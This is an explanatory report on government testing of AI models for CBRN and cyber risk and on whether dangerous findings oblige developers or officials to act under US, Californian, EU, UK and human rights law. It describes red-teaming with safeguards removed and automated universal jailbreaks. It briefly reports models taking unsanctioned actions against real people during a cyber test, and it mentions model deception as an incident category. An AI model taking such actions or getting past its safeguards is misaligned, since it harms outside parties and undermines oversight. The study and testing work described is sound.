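# Government capability evaluations of AI models and the duty to respond to the risks they find

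## What government evaluations test and what a duty to respond would be

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Governments mostly test how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, either by making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or by attacking computer systems. Britain and the United States both set up public bodies for this work in 2023. By May 2026, the five largest American developers had all agreed to give the US body access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

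Testing has become routine, but there is much less agreement about what should follow a bad result. A finding is a conclusion by the testers that a model has a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop people from misusing it) are weak. People who argue about whether a finding does or should oblige anyone to act often have different bodies, different tests and very different responses in mind.

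### The evaluation bodies

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new name is consistent with that order. Most of the center's agreements and published tests predate the 2026 change, so readers will usually see the name CAISI.

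The center's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

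The British body also started as an AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, has no responsibility for release decisions, and does not run its evaluations as a pass/fail test. The paper also expects to see companies "taking action where governments identify potential risks", but no rule requires them to. Here too, companies give access voluntarily, and that access can be good. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of what it could do to computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for testing, as The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

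The European AI Office, which the European Commission created in 2024, supervises the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Under that law, the Commission can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, without waiting for the company to agree.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), mainly a signals intelligence agency, is new to evaluating AI models. President Trump gave it a central role in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Under the order, this scheme must not be interpreted as a licensing requirement. A company can decline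 to share a model, though Breaking Defense (2026) observed that it cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret threshold. The detailed framework is also confidential. Neither the government nor the companies are required to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

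### How an evaluation runs

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Removing safeguards helps because testers can't tell how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and those refusals can fail later.

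Some of the testers come from elsewhere in government. When a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) began in November 2024, it included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. More than ten agencies now take part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The expertise of such people is much of the case for having governments test models, because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon is right requires knowing the answer, and most people who know it hold security clearances.

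The cheapest test is a set of questions, such as DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts wrote them to be ambiguous, so that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask them, and Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

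A model that can answer questions about a task may not be able to carry it out, so evaluators also test agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools over many steps. In cyber security the standard small task is "capture the flag", where the agent must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the agent must carry out all the stages of an attack on a simulated network. Early in 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two of its own ranges. By that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Scores depend partly on how much computing the tester pays for, and AISI has found that raising the usual cap on computing changes the capability it measures.

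These tests can themselves be dangerous. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government stated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. Eight months later, AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cyber test, and it changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

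In the most expensive test, researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, set both the same task, and compare how many succeed. The difference is the "uplift". Active Site ran a laboratory trial of this kind in 2025, and the novices got little benefit from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments for the job. Models from 2026 did better on the same points. These methods are still new. NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in November, and its earlier *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices in general as "only beginning to emerge".

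Testers then attack the model with its safeguards back on, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. CyberScoop reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, the researchers found vulnerabilities and attack methods new to the companies.

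The last step is a report, which normally goes first to the developer. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents finding vulnerabilities and helping companies fix them as one job. Results also go to national security officials and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Some results are made public. AISI published its Mythos results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model.

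### Capability, safeguard weakness and risk

The discussion from here on uses an invented example in which a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. With the safeguards off, 30 out of 100 novices who use the model complete a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a pathogen, compared with 10 out of 100 novices who have only a search engine. With the safeguards on, the testers need forty hours to find a jailbreak that gets the same help from the model.

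The evaluation body now has a finding of capability (20 extra successes per hundred) and a finding of safeguard weakness (the jailbreak). It does not yet have a finding of risk. Risk, in the rough sense of expected harm, also depends on who is out there and what they would do. A crude model is

risk = N × s × u × h

where N is the number of people who would try, s is the share of them who get past the safeguards, u is the added chance of success that the model gives each of those people, and h is the harm from one success. The trial bears on u. The jailbreak bears on s, though forty hours of expert work is not yet a percentage. Nothing in the evaluation bears on N or h, and estimates of those would have to come from intelligence agencies and public health experts.

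If 50 people would try, 10% of them get past the safeguards and u is 0.2, the model adds one expected success. A better filter that cuts s to 1% lowers that to 0.1. If somebody steals the model's weights, the files needed to run it, and removes the safeguards, s rises to 1 and the expected number of added successes becomes 10. The risk varies by a factor of 100 across these cases, even though the model's capability is the same.

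The model is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't, because somebody skilled enough to beat a good filter is likely to need less of the help it blocks. The value of u also comes from a stand-in for one step, while a real weapon takes many, so the true value is lower by an amount nobody has measured.

A model can also have weak safeguards without being very capable. Scale found that models which recognised a DualChem question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. That is a safeguard failure, but answers that are wrong half the time may not help a poisoner much. Whether cyber capabilities raise or lower risk overall is debatable, since a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. Executive Order 14409 is based partly on this idea, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks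 and local utilities get access, where appropriate, to the models that the NSA has found most capable.

### What an obligation consists of

"The government must respond to dangerous findings" leaves most of the rule unspecified. A complete rule for the invented case might be that if an evaluation body finds uplift above 15 percentage points on a listed task, the developer must fix the safeguards to the body's satisfaction within 30 days and before release, or pay a fine. Writing that rule requires the following choices.

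- **Who owes the duty.** Here it is the developer. It could equally be the evaluation body (to pass the finding on), a minister (to decide something) or a legislature (to debate a law).
- **To whom.** This settles who can complain about a breach. If a minister owes the duty only to Parliament, a citizen cannot take it to court. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.
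- **The trigger**, which is the event that sets off the duty. It needs a threshold, such as the 15 points above, or else someone has to judge case by case what counts as dangerous.
- **What the duty requires.** This can be anything from a letter to a ban.
- **By when.** With release three weeks away, a 60-day deadline would protect nobody unless the model also had to wait.
- **What follows a breach.** A fine is one answer, and a court order or a public reprimand would be others. Often the answer is nothing.

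A rule can most easily fail unnoticed in its trigger, the event that starts the duty to respond. If the duty begins only when an official declares a model dangerous, an official who doesn't want to act can avoid making the declaration. If it begins with a test result and testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid it by declining to be tested. The Congressional Research Service raised this second problem in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the American order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part.

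A response is binding if a named party must take a specified action once a trigger occurs and faces a consequence for failing to do so. It is discretionary if an official or company can choose whether to act. A duty to answer lies between the two. Whoever owes it must reply to the finding publicly, with reasons and by a deadline, but need not restrict the model.

The word "duty" also covers different kinds of obligation. A legal duty comes from a statute, a contract or a valid order, and a court or regulator can usually enforce it. A published promise is weaker, and the party that made it can often drop it with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. For example, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not legislated for this in government, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House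 of Commons Library briefing. A moral duty needs no document. Many people would say that someone who learns of a grave danger and could easily reduce it ought to do so, even if no law requires it. Someone could accept that the developer in the invented case has this moral duty and still doubt that a statute should enforce it, perhaps because the tests are too unreliable to be the basis of a legal duty.

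### The range of responses

Even if a duty specified everything else, "respond" could still mean many things. The table shows how the main options would apply to the invented finding, ordered roughly by how much they would burden the developer.

| Response | In the invented case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | The body sends over the trial results and the jailbreak | Whether the company changes anything |
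| Require fixes | An official orders the company to close the jailbreak, and the testers try again | How many hours of failed attacks are enough |
| Publish | The body releases a summary without the jailbreak | Whether anyone acts on it, and who else reads it |
| Strengthen defences | Health agencies improve surveillance; DNA suppliers screen orders more strictly | The model, which goes out on schedule |
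| Exclude from public contracts | Government departments stop buying the model | Sales to everyone else |
| Stage the release | Vetted laboratories get the model first | When the general public gets it |
| Delay the release | The launch moves back 60 days | What happens on day 61 |
| Block the release | The model stays in-house until it passes a new evaluation | Use inside the company, and rivals' models |
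| Withdraw the model | If it is already out, the company cuts off access | Copies that people have downloaded |

How severely a response affects the developer is a poor guide to how much it improves safety. Stricter screening of DNA orders places no burden on the developer, and it works whichever model someone uses, including foreign ones that no agency tested. Blocking one release greatly affects one company but may barely reduce the danger if a competitor is two months behind. The response in the last row also becomes unavailable once a model's weights are published, because no government can recall the copies. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

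The use of a severe measure also does not show that a finding led to it. Anthropic staged the release of Mythos voluntarily. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because of a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons, not because of a dangerous test result. The Congressional Research Service records that the US administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so even the bottom of the table has a real example.

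If a law said only that the developer "shall respond", the developer could comply by sending an email thanking the testers. To require more, the law's drafters would have to specify a row of the table or let a named official choose one. A duty to answer would avoid that choice. The developer in the invented case could release its model on the planned date with the jailbreak still working and still comply fully if it told the public by the deadline that it was doing so and why.

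## What current rules require after a dangerous finding

Suppose the evaluation body in the hypothetical case reports the uplift and the jailbreak three weeks before release. No American federal rule on AI testing would require anyone to delay the release, fix the jailbreak or reply. Britain has no such rule either. In the European Union, the developer would already have a legal duty to reduce the risk, and the European Commission could demand specific measures but would not have to. California would hold the developer to the promises in its own published safety plan, whatever they were.

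### Executive Order 14409

The main American text is section 3 of the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026. Within 60 days, officials "shall" build the cyber benchmark, set its threshold and design the voluntary framework. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government its 30 days of access, and help choose the trusted partners. Every "shall" in the section applies to officials, and none concerns what to do about a model that turns out to be dangerous.

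The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and outsiders have no public definition to check either decision against. The order places no restriction on a model once the director designates it. If reviewers found something alarming on day 29, the developer could still give the model to its partners on day 31. Officials need not tell the developer how the model did, because they share their assessments only "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the threshold is also shared only "as appropriate".

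The one practical effect of a designation is to help spread the model, because section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help defenders get covered models where appropriate. That is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws but would make little sense for one that helps people grow pathogens. The order does not cover the latter anyway, because its benchmark measures only cyber capability. The uplift in the invented case would not count towards the threshold, however large it was.

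Officials also have defensive duties that apply regardless of what tests find. CISA had 30 days to issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These duties amount to the "strengthen defences" response from the earlier table, begun before any finding. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

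Section 3(c) of the order keeps officials from using section 3 to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. In the same month, the administration used one of those powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. American officials can therefore stop a release in at least some circumstances, but the order doesn't specify when they should.

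The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the voluntary scheme might become compulsory in practice, because voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become standards of care, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure. But this prediction about courts and customers concerns joining the scheme more than acting on its results. A company could take part in every review and still have no instructions on what to do after a dangerous finding.

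### The framework finalised in August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration went through it with companies the next day. Because the White House has kept the text confidential, most of what outsiders know about it comes from people whom officials briefed.

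According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The second term is broader than "cyber capabilities", so it might cover a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Nobody outside the process can tell, and the order itself still bases the designation on a cyber benchmark.

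Several reported details of the framework affect what could happen after a finding. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. A finding before release would be most useful for these models, because no one can withdraw them later. Officials have also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to the public release as possible. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, but any finding comes when the launch date is set and there is the least time to fix problems. The review will involve various officials rather than a single office, which leaves open who would have to respond to a finding, if anyone.

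The other rules Axios described limit which employees can use the model during the 30 days and call for high-security storage and detailed access logs. These rules protect the company's property from leaks and theft. Axios mentioned no step to be taken after a dangerous result.

### The CAISI agreements and the White House Accord

The finding in the invented case would more likely come from CAISI (now CAISSI), which does test for biological and chemical risks. Its agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST says the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, "driving voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do. The voluntary improvements are the closest the announcement comes to describing a response to a dangerous finding. The center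 can tell a developer about the jailbreak, and the developer can decide whether to improve its product.

The center would struggle to demand more even if its leaders wanted to. It has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware reported in May, and bills to put it into statute had not passed. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a developer that ignored a finding would not necessarily face embarrassment either. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or toned down, while others think the closer tie could bring the center more prominence and money. The arrangement affects who hears about a finding but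 does not change the developer's obligations.

Six companies made a further set of promises on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas that include cyber, biological and chemical threats
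- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The promise to fix problems commits the companies to respond. Neither the order nor the public description of the CAISI agreements contains such a commitment. But the promise concerns faults in a company's own controls, which are reported to its board. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord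 on Thursday* (2026). Missing these deadlines would not break any law.

### What earlier federal policy required

For about nineteen months, American policy specified what the government's AI evaluation center, then called the AI Safety Institute, should do with a serious finding. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, gave the center a series of tasks. The text is still available on govinfo, the government's document service.

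Before a model's release, the institute had to share feedback about the risks it found, and about suitable mitigations, with the developer, the President's national security adviser and other agencies. If it or another agency determined that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the government was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer mainly through the institute. Other agencies that tested models had 30 days to pass their results to the institute. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the President on what it had found, whether it had thought mitigation necessary, and how well the mitigations had worked. The Department of Energy had a similar duty for nuclear and radiological risks, and had to recommend in its yearly assessment whether corrective action was needed.

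In the invented case, the memorandum would have required officials to contact the developer within the three weeks and to include the finding in a yearly report to the President some months later. The developer could have ignored the message. Testing was voluntary under the memorandum too, and these provisions gave no one power to stop a release. The memorandum imposed duties on government bodies, toward each other and toward the company. Still, an official who failed to pass on a finding would have been disobeying the President, and the yearly report made it harder to overlook a recommended fix that was never made. The memorandum also covered chemical and biological weapons, which the 2026 order leaves out.

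The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the next administration's main statement of policy, was a list of recommended actions with no legal force of its own. It gave the center the lead in assessing models for national security risks and treated it as one part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware, the plan also called for regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. This could matter for a duty to respond, since a regulator that already has power over, say, hospital equipment could treat a test result as grounds for using that power, though the plan did not require regulators to do so.

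Three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. An accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI. The published part of the new memorandum contains no instruction to pass dangerous findings to developers or to report on them yearly. It provides for a classified annex, which may contain such instructions. In the public texts, the government's duty to tell a developer what it found has weakened from "shall share feedback" to sharing "as appropriate".

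The new memorandum also shows that its drafters could make a response mandatory when they chose to. Heads of defence and intelligence agencies "shall direct", as far as the law permits, the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on. An agency head can waive the requirement for up to a year but must report the waiver to the White House in writing within 30 days. The requirement applies to repeated conduct by a supplier, not to a dangerous test result.

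### California, New York and Illinois

State laws go further than federal policy because they impose legal duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) is the model for these laws. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it lets companies choose their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims. One aim is to produce evidence for later policy. The law was not meant to restrict which models a company can release.

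A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy a model. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

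Californian law requires a developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. Suppose the developer in the invented case had written in its framework that it would not release any model with an uplift above 15 percentage points until it had closed all known jailbreaks. Releasing on schedule would then break the law, and the state's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework said only that the company would "consider appropriate mitigations", the same release would probably be lawful. The statute requires a company to have thresholds but lets it choose them. A company could also respond to an awkward finding by lowering the standard in its framework, but it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

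SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A test result would not usually count, because the definition covers events such as a death or injury that follows the theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The invented finding describes only something that could happen, so the developer would not have to report it as an incident.

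New York came closer to a ban. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The hypothetical finding would have been strong evidence in a case against the developer under the original wording, but under the amended law it would mainly help to check the developer's statements and its compliance with its own plan.

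Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds safety audits, as Crowell & Moring note. California laws signed in October 2026 also create a process for validating AI auditors. Audits could make a company's promises harder to evade, because an outsider checks whether it kept them, but they don't by themselves commit the company to stop. All three laws also face some uncertainty because a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI.

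### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has duties that apply even before anyone finds a danger. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as a question-and-answer page from the European Commission explains. A model falls into this class if it is very capable or has a large effect on the EU market, and the Act presumes that it does if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer in the invented case may therefore be in breach from the day it releases a model with an unmitigated risk, even if no European official has heard of the jailbreak.

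The Commission's Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies what the vague instruction to "mitigate" requires. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sets risk tiers in advance, defined by what a model can do, and decides whether the risk from each new model is acceptable. The risks it must always consider include CBRN and cyber attacks. If the risk is not acceptable, the company commits not to proceed until it is, which may mean holding the model back, restricting it or recalling it. Of the rules covered here, this one most clearly ties a finding to a required action. Its weakness, as in California, is that the company draws up the tiers and judges the risk itself. The difference is that the company must also report its reasoning to the AI Office, which can disagree and has legal powers to act on the disagreement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that has not signed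 must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as escalating from requesting documents to evaluating the model and then to demanding measures. The first step is Article 91, which lets the AI Office request technical documentation. A provider that does not answer, or gives misleading information, faces a fine.

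After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office "may conduct evaluations" on either of two grounds, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. It may do so if the documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusal, according to Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*.

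Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", according to the text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. It can ask the provider to comply with its documentation and related duties, to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

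The conditions differ between measures, which would matter in the invented case. A request for mitigation has to rest on the AI Office's own evaluation, so a finding by the American center or UK AISI would not be enough. The Commission would have to test the model itself or appoint someone to do it. The clause on restriction and recall, which are more severe measures, does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. The Commission might argue that this clause lets it act on a foreign finding, though the company would presumably reply that a recall cannot be easier to order than mitigation.

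Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

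| Step | Operative verb | Who can choose not to act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider assesses and mitigates the risk (Article 55) | "shall" | Nobody |
| Scientific panel sends a warning (Article 90) | "may" | The panel |
| AI Office evaluates the model (Article 92) | "may" | The AI Office |
| Provider gives access, once asked (Article 92) | "shall" | Nobody, without risking a fine |
| AI Office opens a structured dialogue (Article 93) | "may" | The AI Office |
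| Commission requests mitigation, restriction or recall (Article 93) | "may" | The Commission |
| Commission fines a provider that does not comply (Article 101) | "may" | The Commission |

The Act imposes a binding duty on the provider wherever it mentions the provider, but it never requires the Commission to act. Even if the AI Office fully confirmed the hypothetical finding, no provision would require it to proceed to Article 93. The Act also does not require a general-purpose model to stay off the market during an evaluation, and three weeks is a short time in which to consult the board, set a deadline for access, run the tests and hold talks.

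According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission's powers under that article have applied only since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' own duties began. There is no known case of the Commission requesting measures under Article 93 in the four months since. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated version of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, keeps the powers to evaluate models, appoint experts and request access.

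### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models only by agreement, so a company does not have to respond to its findings or delay a release. A minister could ask the company to wait but has no AI-specific power to require it, and creating such a power would take an Act of Parliament.

Companies have still fixed weaknesses that the institute's testers found, and they have good commercial reasons to want free work from people who can break their safeguards. But because access is voluntary, an institute that publicly embarrassed a developer over one model might not get to see the next. The AI Office doesn't face this risk because the EU has the right to demand access, backed by fines.

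### The rules side by side

The table covers rules written for AI models. General law, such as negligence or emergency powers, may add duties or powers of its own.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | What a finding obliges | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The NSA for cyber; CAISSI and partner agencies for cyber, biological and chemical risks | No | Nothing from the developer; officials share cyber assessments "as appropriate" | Nobody under the order or the known terms of the agreements; officials have used export controls |
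| California | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer must assess its models; no government test | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | No agency under SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois | The developer; auditors as well in Illinois | As in California, broadly | Mainly disclosure, on the Californian model | No agency, under the design both states followed |
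| European Union | The provider; the AI Office if it chooses | Yes for the provider, which must also give the AI Office access on request | The provider must mitigate systemic risk in any case; the Commission may request further measures | The Commission, through a request backed by fines |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | No | Nothing | Nobody under AI-specific law |

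## Whether knowing of a risk creates a legal duty to act on it

European human rights law partly supports the idea that a government that knows of a serious danger has a legal duty to act on it, even if no rule on AI requires it to. American law mostly rejects that idea, except where a statute tells officials what they must do. No court appears to have applied either body of law to a finding from an AI evaluation, so anyone applying them to the invented model has to reason from cases about other dangers, namely an obsessive teacher, a rubbish tip and the abuse of a child.

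### European human rights law

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights reads it as sometimes requiring governments to protect people, as well as not to kill them. The court set out its test in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police heard about his behaviour from the school during 1987, and in March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father. Under the court's test, a government breaches Article 2 in such a case if all of the following are true:

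- The authorities knew about the risk, or ought to have known about it at the time.
- It was a "real and immediate" risk to life.
- It threatened an identified individual or individuals.
- It came from the criminal acts of a third party.
- The authorities failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted it.

The Osmans lost. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times without finding him mentally ill, and nothing tied the teacher to the vandalism at the family's home, so the judges saw no point at which the police should have recognised a threat to life. They added that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. But they rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would count as a breach. The senior English judge Lord Phillips later described the *Osman* standard as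 "a very high degree of risk" (quoted in Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims*, 2022).

The case closest to an AI evaluation is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), because the authorities had a written expert warning. In May 1991 three experts reported to a Turkish court that a rubbish tip in Istanbul had no means of preventing a methane explosion and that people were living fifty metres from it. The councils that used the tip had the report within three weeks. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the problems, but Istanbul's city council opposed this. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives.

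The judges rejected Turkey's arguments that the danger had not been immediate and that moving a tip or rehousing a slum takes years of planning. They found that the danger had existed throughout the two years and could only have grown, and that a gas-extraction system might have averted the explosion at a reasonable cost. They did not require the authorities to have known who would die, since the risk was to people living near the tip. They also held that warning the residents, which nobody had done, would not have been enough without practical measures.

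Suppose UK AISI finds, as in the invented case, that a model triples novices' success at one step in making a pathogen and that a jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards.

| Element of the test | How the AISI finding compares |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong: AISI is part of a government department and did the tests itself |
| Real risk to life | Doubtful: the trial measured what novices could do, but nobody knows whether anyone will try |
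| Immediate risk | Arguable: release is three weeks away, and the danger would last as long as the model was available |
| Identified people | Weak: an outbreak could reach anyone |
| A third party's crime | Met, if somebody uses the model to make a weapon |
| Steps within the authorities' powers | Partly met: officials can press for a fix and alert health agencies, but AISI cannot block the release |

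The claim would probably fail on this evidence, because no attacker is known and a judge would have to treat the model's capability alone as a real and immediate risk to life. Intelligence about a particular plot could change that, even if it did not identify the victims. In *Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017), the court found a breach over the Beslan school siege of 2004, partly because officials knew days beforehand that militants were planning an attack in the area, linked to a school. If the security services learned that a group was using the model to grow a pathogen, AISI's report would help show how serious the plot was.

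A government cannot always escape the duty by staying ignorant. Stoyanova, in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, notes that the court has consistently extended the duty to risks the authorities ought to have known about. The government's own role in creating the risk also matters. The Turkish authorities had set up the rubbish tip and authorised its operation, whereas no British official authorises an AI model. According to Lord Phillips, a much lower degree of risk engages Article 2 when the risk comes from something a public authority itself plans to do. A hospital or ministry that deployed the model despite AISI's finding might therefore be easier to sue than an institute that had only tested it.

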